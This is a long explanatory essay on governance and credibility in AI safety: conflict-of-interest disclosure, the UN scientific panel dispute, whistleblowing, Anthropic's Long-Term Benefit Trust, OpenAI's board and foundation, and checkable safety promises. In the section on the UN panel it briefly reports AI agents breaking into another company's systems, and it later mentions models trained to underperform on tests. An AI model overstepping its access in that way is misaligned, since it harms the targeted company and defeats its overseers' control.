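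Epoch AI's *Funders* page is now much more informative. It dates every large grant and gives an amount for nearly all of them, so a reader can work out that Coefficient Giving has awarded Epoch about $47.8 million since June 2022, almost half of it in October 2026. The page also lists paid and joint work with AI companies, including two OpenAI projects in 2026, but gives no amounts. A reader can see that Epoch still works with OpenAI, whose models it tests, but not how much income Epoch would lose if that work ended. Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. Its reason is that it will then have more to spend if AI grows quickly, which is when it expects its work to matter most.

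### Three conflict-of-interest policies

METR, Coefficient Giving and the newsletter Transformer have each published rules on conflicts of interest, which differ most in who sees the disclosures. METR puts its disclosures in the reports that the conflicts might affect, which is the best place for them, but it discloses only conflicts it has not mitigated. If METR reassigns a reviewer and considers the problem solved, readers may never hear of it and have to trust METR's judgement. METR could easily add a line about mitigated conflicts too.

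At Coefficient Giving, staff who investigate grants update a list of their ties at least once a year. The legal team reviews the lists and decides how to handle each conflict. It can inform the other people who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or take the investigator off the case, depending partly on how strong the conflict is and whether anyone else can do the work. Staff face no penalty for disclosing too much, but failing to disclose can be treated as a performance issue. This is a sensible incentive, since the person with the tie is often the only one who knows about it. However, the process is internal, so applicants who suspect that a friendship led to their rejection can't check the lists.

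Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* takes nearly the opposite approach. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly. The reporter may still write about its competitors or the wider industry, but the article must disclose the marriage. This helps readers because a harsh story about a competitor could benefit the spouse's employer. But Transformer discloses only romantic and financial relationships, and says it will not disclose friendships. Many people on both sides of the field know each other socially, so this leaves out the most common kind of tie. Coefficient asks about close friendships but keeps the answers private.

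Transformer's staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover, or in funds that specialize in AI. Coefficient bars its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list, and its investment rules also cover bets on prediction markets. But its public policy defines a conflict as one between "an individual's private interests" and that person's duties at Coefficient. This definition leaves out Coefficient's largest tie to an AI lab, the Anthropic shares owned by its main donors' foundation, because those shares are not any staff member's private interest. A grant investigator could therefore follow every rule without having to mention them.

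### Recusal in a small field

*Recusal* means stepping out of a decision because of a conflict of interest. It works well when only one person has the conflict and somebody equally qualified can take over. A full recusal covers choosing the question, seeing the drafts and discussing the case with colleagues, as well as the final vote, because someone who designs the tests and then skips the vote has already had most of their influence.

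In a small field, there may be nobody to replace a reviewer who steps aside because of a conflict. Suppose that five people at an evaluator understand a certain kind of test, and that each has a 40% chance of having a tie to any given lab. If the ties are independent, the evaluator will fail to find three reviewers without ties for about one lab in three. It then has to choose between a reviewer with a conflict, a reviewer who knows less and no review. Using the reviewer with a conflict can be the best option, provided that the evaluator discloses the conflict in its report. Recusal also doesn't help when the conflict comes from the organization's own funding and a donor's shares could influence everyone on the staff.

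Prominent experts who hold several roles pose a related problem. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, chaired an international report on AI safety for the British government. In 2025 the government awarded a £720,000 contract without competition to Mila, the research institute he founded. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that he also joined the advisory board of a funding program and leads a project that the program funds. Kahl objects that each role can be properly governed on its own while nobody shows that they have checked the combination. Governments have good reason to want Bengio in all these roles. But each committee sees only its own part, so he should have a single public list of them.

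### The dispute over the UN's AI panel

Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who assess AI's risks and benefits for governments. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which founded the panel, requires candidates to disclose every financial, professional and personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and requires members to keep their disclosures current. It also encourages donors to support the panel through publicly disclosed contributions. But it does not specify who reviews the members' declarations, whether the public can read them or when a member must step aside.

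In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues criticized the panel's disclosures in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The panel's first report named its donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. But it did not include the amounts, the conditions or any declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues said that these omissions were not evidence of capture and that they did not doubt the members' integrity. They wanted itemized declarations, a standing committee with rules for recusal, and pooled funding so that nobody could connect one donor with one finding.

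The article's own disclosures are at the bottom. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, had received grants from the Omidyar Network. Both disclosures are relevant, but a reader who stops halfway will miss them.

On September 25, 2026, Byline Times (2026), a British news outlet, reported ties between the panel and funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, under a headline saying that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The UN's published position, in its *FAQ*, predates the dispute. It says that members must disclose interests that could create a conflict, and that this duty, along with serving in a personal capacity, helps keep their advice impartial. It also says that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, but it neither admits nor denies that any conflict exists.

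An acknowledgement of conflicts could mean that the UN found a problem, or only that members had declared their interests as the resolution requires. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) states that identifying a potential conflict "does not automatically mean" that one exists, because someone still has to assess the particular case. The panel keeps individual declarations confidential and has a committee review them, while the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, as Tucker and colleagues point out. If the UN had published its members' declarations this way from the start, Byline Times would have had much less to expose, and readers could have judged the ties for themselves.

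The panel's conduct doesn't settle whether donors influenced it either. Four days before the Byline Times report, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a severe assessment of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This hardly looks like a favor to OpenAI's investors. But a donor can hold shares in a lab and also fear what labs are building, as Jaan Tallinn does, so a harsh verdict doesn't rule out donor influence.

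### What experiments say about disclosure

All these policies assume that people who learn of a conflict will adjust for it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this assumption with 147 students. Some students guessed how much money was in jars of coins after a brief look from a distance. Others, acting as advisers, could examine the jars closely and wrote suggestions for the guessers. The researchers paid the guessers for accuracy. They paid one group of advisers for the guessers' accuracy too, and paid the others more when the guesses were higher. They told only some of the guessers with a conflicted adviser how that adviser was paid.

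| Adviser's situation | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| Paid for high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate by another $4.00. The guessers became more skeptical, and their guesses fell $6.02 below the advice they received, instead of $3.35. But this extra $2.67 discount did not offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left the guesses $1.33 higher, and the guessers earned less. The researchers suggested that the advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the guessers to discount their advice, and that they may have felt a warning gave them permission to be biased.

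The effect is probably smaller in AI, because the students were anonymous and had no reputations to protect, whereas an evaluator that exaggerates can lose its standing for years. Disclosure may also discourage advisers from accepting conflicts in the first place. In later experiments, reported in *Nothing to Declare* (Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict were more likely to turn it down if they would have to disclose it.

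Readers can also discount research too bluntly when it discloses a conflict. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent summaries of invented drug trials to 503 American doctors, of whom 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether its summary named a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no one as the funder. The doctors took rigor into account, and their odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a highly rigorous trial as after a moderately rigorous one.

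Naming a company as a trial's funder cut the odds that doctors would prescribe the drug by about a third compared with naming no funder, and by about half compared with naming the NIH. If half the doctors would prescribe a drug after an NIH-funded trial, this implies that only about 34% would after an identical company-funded one. The reduction was about as large for the most rigorous trials as for the weakest.

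Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the journal that published the study, argued that readers should judge a trial by its design and data instead of its funder. That would be right if rigor removed the bias, but the review by Lundh and colleagues suggests that it does not. The doctors therefore had some reason to trust rigorous trials less because of their funding, but they had no way to tell which ones deserved less trust.

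A safety organization should therefore remove the conflicts of interest it can and disclose the rest. If it takes a lab's money and discloses it, the organization may still become less careful, and readers may discount even its soundest work. It should weigh those risks when deciding whether to accept the money. Where a conflict has to remain, a colleague who doesn't share it should make the judgement calls, because disclosing a conflict may make the person who has it less scrupulous. The organization can also commit to its tests in advance and publish the raw results, which gives readers a better basis for judging the work than the funder's name.

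### When staff can speak freely

Management decides what an organization discloses, but current and former employees can reveal what management would rather leave out. Their silence can also inform outsiders, but only if they were free to speak. In a hypothetical example, an observer thinks it 50% likely that a lab is hiding a serious safety problem. When staff are free to talk, someone speaks out within a year at 60% of labs with such a problem and at 10% of labs without one, so a year of silence should lower the observer's estimate to 31%. If contracts bar staff from talking and those rates fall to 5% and 1%, a year of silence should lower the estimate only to 49%.

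For years, OpenAI limited what its former employees could say about it. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that the company asked departing staff to sign a *non-disparagement agreement*, a promise never to criticize it. People who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

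OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then reported that his signature was on documents that allowed the company to take back equity. Within days, OpenAI dropped the terms and told former staff that it would not hold them to their promise not to criticize the company, unless the promise was mutual. Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. He said that the company was removing them and that people who had signed were free to raise safety concerns.

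A lab that changes its exit terms to let former staff speak can make the change credible by publishing its standard exit agreement and letting anyone who signed a different one say so. Pay can still discourage criticism even if no contract forbids it, because employees who are waiting for shares to vest, or for a chance to sell them, lose money if they resign too soon.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some kinds of staff speech. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing or gagging employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only reports to state or federal authorities or to people with authority inside the company, so it does not cover posts on social media. The largest developers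 must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought its staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. That could protect someone who reports that a company misdescribed its safety risks to investors. European Union whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They can protect someone who goes public, though usually only after official channels have failed or when the danger is imminent.

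The most widely read AI resignation of 2026 would have been a poor fit for any of these laws. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote on X that it and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were locked in a race. He urged other researchers to speak up too, and a month later Bengio urged those who put safety first to leave the labs.

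Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That makes his warning more believable, since someone who only wanted attention could have waited for the money. He still owned OpenAI equity, but he had criticized that company too. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared pressure would make it cut corners later. He had also worked there for only four months. His resignation is therefore good evidence of what he and his colleagues believed about the danger, but weak evidence that Anthropic had broken any promise.

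Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*), although Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Two of Anthropic's senior researchers did respond in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on *alignment* (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quoted him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that senior staff were the most worried.

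An admission that the company has no plan, made weeks before it sells shares, is hard to explain as advertising, though critics who regard talk of doom as advertising can explain the 10% figure that way. The replies also suggest that senior staff at Anthropic can say uncomfortable things and keep their jobs. They are weaker evidence that junior staff can do the same, or that staff can criticize a particular decision rather than discuss the general danger. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated resignations or mass statements from leading labs since 2023. That total doesn't measure how many employees agree, because it leaves out people who share the concern but stay quiet.

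By early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI, where he led the writing of its safety reports. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) reported that he called the company's culture "broken", and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Robinson's job matters because outsiders rely on the safety reports and he knew how OpenAI produced them. But both statements are too general for a reader to tell whether any published report was wrong. If Robinson named a finding that the company had softened or left out, OpenAI would have to produce the earlier draft or explain why it would not.

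## Giving independent people power over the organization

An organization makes its stated motives more credible when it gives people with no stake in its profits the power to overrule its leaders. These people can reverse a bad decision, which staff who tell the public about it can't do. The nonprofit is an older, simpler version of this idea, because its leaders give up any right to the profits.

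### Why a ban on profits reassures people

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) that nonprofits provide so much of certain services because the people who pay for them often can't judge what they are getting. A donor who gives a relief agency $100 to feed a family abroad never sees the meals. If the agency had owners, they could spend $40 on food, keep $60 and go on receiving donations. A nonprofit may take in more than it spends, but the *nondistribution constraint* forbids it from paying the surplus to the people who control it. Its managers therefore gain much less by skimping on the food, so the donor has some reason to trust them without being able to check.

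The ban also works as a costly signal, because a founder motivated by money has more to lose by giving up profits. But managers can still award themselves high salaries, chase prestige or do a poor job, and the state officials who enforce the ban look closely at very few charities.

A leading AI lab can't work within this ban, because investors buy shares to receive profits. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised nearly $120 billion from its stock market listing and a private share sale in the same week of November 2026. That is about a fifth of the $592.5 billion that Giving USA estimated Americans gave to all charities in 2024. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019 because donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted.

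Hansmann's theory also fits AI labs poorly because it concerns people who can't judge what they pay for. A business that pays for Claude can see whether it writes good code. The people who can't judge the product are members of the public, who may never buy anything from the lab but could be harmed by a dangerous model. A ban on profits would weaken one motive for risking their safety but leave others, such as the wish to be first or the belief that a rival would do worse.

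Anthropic and OpenAI are instead *public benefit corporations*, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce this duty, and only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that directors may consider the public but are not accountable to it. Each company has therefore put another body above its board.

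### A test for any independent body

Seven questions help to show how much power such a body really has.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its members? | People with no stake in the organization, by a published process | The chief executive |
| Who can remove them? | Their fellow members or a court, for stated reasons | Managers or investors, whenever they disagree |
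| What can it block? | Specific decisions, such as the release of a model | Nothing, because it only advises |
| What information does it receive? | The same safety reports as management, and private access to staff | Whatever management chooses to present |
| Who can enforce its rights? | The body itself or a public official | Only the organization it oversees |
| Who can amend its charter? | Nobody, unless the body agrees | A majority of shareholders |
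| Has it ever said no? | Yes, and the decision held | Nobody outside can tell |

A body with reassuring answers to all seven questions could still do harm if its members turned out to be foolish or corrupt, because nobody could correct it. Some limit on its power is therefore reasonable, but it matters who can impose it. A court that can remove a trustee for misconduct threatens the body's independence less than an investor who can remove one for delaying a product.

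### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust owns a single Class T share, which lets the trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors but gives the trust no claim on profits and no vote on ordinary shareholder matters. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the number of directors the trust could elect would grow in stages. Since February 2026 the trust has had the right to choose four of the seven directors.

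Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had closed its Nasdaq offering of 1.127 billion Class A shares. The buyers received very little power, because the founders' company holds 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a single Class F share, and all the Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, hold shares with no general vote.

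Before Anthropic's listing, there were reports that the trust had chosen four of the seven directors, that the founders would get extra votes, and that holders of 85% of the voting power could remove the trust. Anthropic's S-1 filing of October 26 confirms the founders' extra votes, which also let them elect the three directors the trust does not choose. Investors with preferred shares had chosen one of those three before the listing.

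The report about the four directors was nearly right, but in October the trust had filled only three of the four seats it had the right to fill. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous loops (2026), pointed out that Jay Kreps had resigned in May and that the trust had not replaced him. That left the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. For those months, the trust was entitled to a majority but did not have one, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie.

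The 85% figure is harder to confirm. The cover of the S-1 describes the trust's rights but gives no threshold for ending them, and loops found nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the trust. Any such rule is probably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* notes that the company has acknowledged that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

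If the threshold is 85% and the founders' special share counts toward it, the listing changed who could remove the trust. Outside shareholders hold at most 49.9% of the votes, so they would need the founders' help. The founders have 50.1% from the special share and would need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes, including their own. The founders, who run the company, are now best placed to assemble that majority.

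#### Who chooses the trustees

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They choose their own successors by majority vote, but Anthropic (2026) said in January that they do so "in consultation with Anthropic". They must also give advance notice to the nominating and governance committee of the company's board.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee that helps oversee board appointments. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to consist of independent directors, but Amodei can serve because Nasdaq exempts companies that one party controls. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, explains that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the independent trust's power over the board.

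The trust also needs the committee's agreement to appoint the "designated" director, who holds one of the trust's four seats, or to remove that director without cause. The committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of employees. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, describes this rule. The trust fully controls three seats and the founders control three, so the designated director could decide a dispute between them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees might use their votes to defend safety, since many joined Anthropic because of it, but many also own shares that could lose value if a product is delayed.

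A trustee who owns no shares in the company may still hope for a job there. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026. He left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). This doesn't show that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. But a rule barring trustees from working for Anthropic for two years after they leave would spare outsiders from wondering whether the prospect of a job had influenced them.

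When Anthropic filed its S-1, the four people on the trust were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. People with these backgrounds may be very good at noticing when an executive avoids a question, but they would need help to tell whether a test for dangerous behavior was any good.

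#### What the trust can stop

The trust cannot directly block the release of a model. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the S-1 rules out any authority for trustees over daily management or strategy. A few days before the filing, the Wall Street Journal described the trust as able to block important decisions, in an article also published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Both accounts can be true if the trust acts through its directors. The charter that loops read required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which would give the trust's directors time to object.

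It isn't clear that a decision to release a dangerous model would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement that management defer to the board on such a question. But the trust's directors have a way to get the relevant information, because two of them, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee.

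Enforcement is the trust's weakest point. According to the legal account quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the company and groups of shareholders who have owned enough of it for long enough can enforce the trust agreement, but the public can't. If the trustees neglected safety to help the share price, the only people who could sue them would be those who had benefited.

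The founders' extra votes will eventually lapse, once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust may matter most in ten or twenty years, when different people run Anthropic and outsiders know less about their motives. That is a good reason to settle the trust's rules on appointments and enforcement now.

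### OpenAI's board and foundation

OpenAI's independent board removed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 but could not keep him out. The nonprofit board controlled the company, including its profit-making arm. Several directors had left that year, leaving six, three of whom were OpenAI executives. On November 17 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that he was coming back, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

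OpenAI's board would have done well on most of the seven questions. Investors could not remove its members, and it could dismiss the chief executive without anyone's permission. But it was poorly informed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. The board also gave employees almost no evidence for its decision to dismiss Altman, when they were expecting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Their protest may have reflected loyalty to Altman, but it would also have been a rational response to a barely explained decision that could cost them money.

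People still disagree about whether the dispute concerned safety. Stokel-Walker reports that an outside review found the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from safety concerns. The distinction may matter less than it seems, because a board that believes its chief executive is misleading it can't rely on what he reports about safety either, so it needs to be able to remove him.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all of its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted certain conditions. The main ones in the Delaware attorney general's announcement were these:

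- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and see the information that its directors receive.
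- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must not also be directors of the company.
- OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

On paper, the foundation is stronger than Anthropic's trust in two important ways. The foundation's committee can stop the release of a model, whereas the trust can only choose some of the people who might stop it. A public official can also enforce the conditions, so the foundation's powers don't depend on the goodwill of the company or its shareholders.

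Its main weakness is that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so to overrule the company they would have to overrule themselves. The exceptions are the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, is a well-known alignment researcher, so he could judge a safety test for himself. The foundation also gets richer as OpenAI does. As Hansmann's theory requires, its directors can't keep the money, but they can look forward to giving it away. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

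The committee is also a backstop. Ordinarily, an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee has to notice a bad decision in time and be willing to reverse it.

#### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI, accusing its leaders of abandoning the charitable mission he had funded. A federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). The verdict doesn't prove that OpenAI kept to its mission, since a jury can reject a claim without approving of everything the defendant did. Musk also owned a competing AI company, which gave him a reason to sue OpenAI whether or not its leaders had abandoned the mission.

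The case shows how hard it is for a donor to enforce a nonprofit's promises, even if the donor is the richest person in the world and can pay for years of litigation. Enforcement is mostly up to the two attorneys general. Outsiders did learn some information from the trial, where former directors testified under oath that Altman had misled them. An independent body can seldom count on a lawsuit to make its complaints public, so it needs the right to publish them itself.

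### Whether such bodies give way when it matters

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter argue that independent guardians of a company's mission tend to fail. Their paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, is named after the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. The directors chose their own successors and could override Unilever. In 2021 they announced that they would not renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts, lawsuits and sales of Unilever shares by American states followed. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to the brand.

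Gioino's account of the paper links the dispute to a fall of more than $20 billion in Unilever's market value. That figure probably overstates the dispute's effect, because Unilever also warned investors about rising costs in the week of the announcement. But the outcome for the directors is clear, and Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. Its board tried to remove a chief executive it considered untrustworthy, but he stayed, and the directors and several leading safety researchers left.

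Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have given guardians this kind of power over investors, and the third is Anthropic. Guardians lost the only two open confrontations, but two cases are too few to show that guardians must lose, and in both the guardians acted suddenly and with few allies. Fried's statement to Gioino that Altman had selected OpenAI's current board goes too far, because Adam D'Angelo voted to remove Altman and kept his seat.

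Defenders of these bodies reply that outsiders can't see most of the bodies' influence, because managers who know that the trustees would object to a plan may drop it before anyone votes. Fried partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic's trust can influence the company's direction but can't push too far, because a supermajority of investors could end the trust. He said this in June 2026, before the founders received their special share. The founders may now pose more of a threat to the trust than they did then, and investors less.

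Trustees' private influence over managers depends on what the managers expect to happen if they refuse a request. If they expect the trustees to give in, they have no reason to agree to anything they don't find persuasive. But trustees who would lose an open fight can still have influence if the fight would hurt the company. At its listing price, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.4 trillion. If all the trustees resigned in protest and the share price fell by just 1%, shareholders would lose about $14 billion, which could well be more than the cost of delaying a model by two months. Managers would take the threat seriously only if they thought the trustees were willing to resign. That threat is more believable from trustees who own no shares and have secure careers elsewhere than from trustees who hope to work for the company.

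Outsiders still need a way to tell whether the trust influences the company quietly or not at all. When Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson left the trust in January 2026, both praised how seriously Anthropic's leaders took safety. They had no shares to protect, but their statements appeared in the company's own announcement and did not mention any decision that the trust had changed. The trust could provide better evidence by publishing a yearly count of how often it asked for a change and how often the company agreed or refused, with a delay to protect business secrets. It could also explain what part, if any, the trustees played in the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview or in changes to the company's safety policy. Publishing a false account would be risky because former trustees who were free to speak could contradict it.

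Until then, an outsider should assume that these bodies can slow a decision or make it more embarrassing, but can't stop one that the founders, staff and investors all want. They are still useful because many safety decisions divide a company's leaders, and a few independent directors could then decide the outcome.

### The board of a small nonprofit

A nonprofit that criticizes the labs' governance should expect people to ask the same questions about its own. A hypothetical evaluator might have 30 employees and a five-person board made up of its executive director, a co-founder, a professor who writes papers with the staff, a retired regulator, and an employee of the foundation that provides 60% of its budget. As at most American charities, its directors choose their successors and can change the bylaws. Only the retired regulator has no obvious reason to please the executive director or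 the funder.

American charities must report how many of their directors are independent on Form 990, an annual tax filing that anyone can read. The form defines independence mostly by pay and business dealings. It explicitly allows donors to count as independent, however much they give, and friendships don't matter. The evaluator could therefore truthfully report that three of its five directors were independent, including the one who works for its main funder. Readers would learn more from a public register of the directors' ties.

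The state attorney general can enforce the charity's duties but is unlikely to examine a small evaluator unless something has gone badly wrong. In practice, the main funder has the most power, because it can decline to renew the grant. If that funder also owns shares in a lab, giving its employee a board seat worsens the conflict of interest. The evaluator could instead send the funder regular reports and give the seat to someone with no connection to the funder or the lab.

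An evaluator's independent directors should not be able to block inconvenient reports, although a lab's should be able to block the release of a dangerous model. If they could, a single director with friends at a lab might delay bad news about it. The board should be able to dismiss the executive director, approve the budget and check that staff followed the conflict-of-interest policy, while the researchers decide what the evidence shows. Staff also need a way to reach an independent director without going through the executive director, who otherwise controls most of what the board hears. The OpenAI board of 2023 had the power to dismiss its chief executive but lacked that kind of information from staff, and a board of five volunteers who meet four times a year could easily have the same problem.

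## Making promises that outsiders can check

Directors or trustees who can overrule an organization's leaders need to know what those leaders promised. Outsiders depend on promises even more, because they can't overrule anyone. But many promises about AI safety are too vague for anyone to say what would break them.

A promise is checkable if someone who distrusts the organization could tell from public evidence whether the organization kept it. Suppose a lab says, "We will not release a powerful model until its safeguards are strong enough." The lab could release any model and claim to have kept its word. The table rewrites this promise with the missing parts, using invented details.

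| Part | What the vague promise leaves open | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What counts as powerful | "If a model completes more than 30% of the tasks in a named set of hacking tests," |
| Required action | What the lab will do, and what counts as strong enough | "we will not release it until outside testers have spent 200 hours failing to get around its safeguards." |
| Deadline | When the lab will check | "We will run the hacking tests every three months and before each release." |
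| Public record | What outsiders will see | "We will publish every score within 14 days, including scores below 30%." |
| Named judge | Who decides | "Evaluator X will decide whether the model passed 30% and whether the safeguards held." |
| Procedure and price for a change | Whether the promise will still exist next year | "Our board can weaken these terms only after 90 days' public notice. The old terms will still cover any model already in training, and we will forfeit $50 million now in escrow." |

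The lab has to publish low scores as well as high ones. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether a model stayed below 30% or the lab never ran the test.

The payment for changing a promise works like the bet that Schelling's house buyer made, and it deters the lab only if it is large enough. A lab that expects to earn $200 million by releasing a model early would pay the $50 million. Keeping the old terms for models already in training may therefore be more effective than the payment, because the lab can't escape a promise just as it starts to constrain it. The lab should have to pay only when it weakens the promise, so that it can still make improvements for free.

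Precise promises have drawbacks too. A lab could train its model to do badly on the named tests, and tests that make sense in 2026 may be useless in 2027. Letting the judge replace the tests helps with both problems, but the lab then has to accept that it doesn't control exactly what it has promised.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The work needed a lot of computing power, or *compute*, which the company's product teams also wanted. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The pledge looked firm because it gave a number and a time limit.

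OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team had never received close to 20%. They also said senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, had written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

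Outsiders could not check the pledge, partly because nobody had defined it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later found that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If that figure is a share of the same total as the pledged 20%, it breaks the pledge under the first two interpretations but is consistent with the third.

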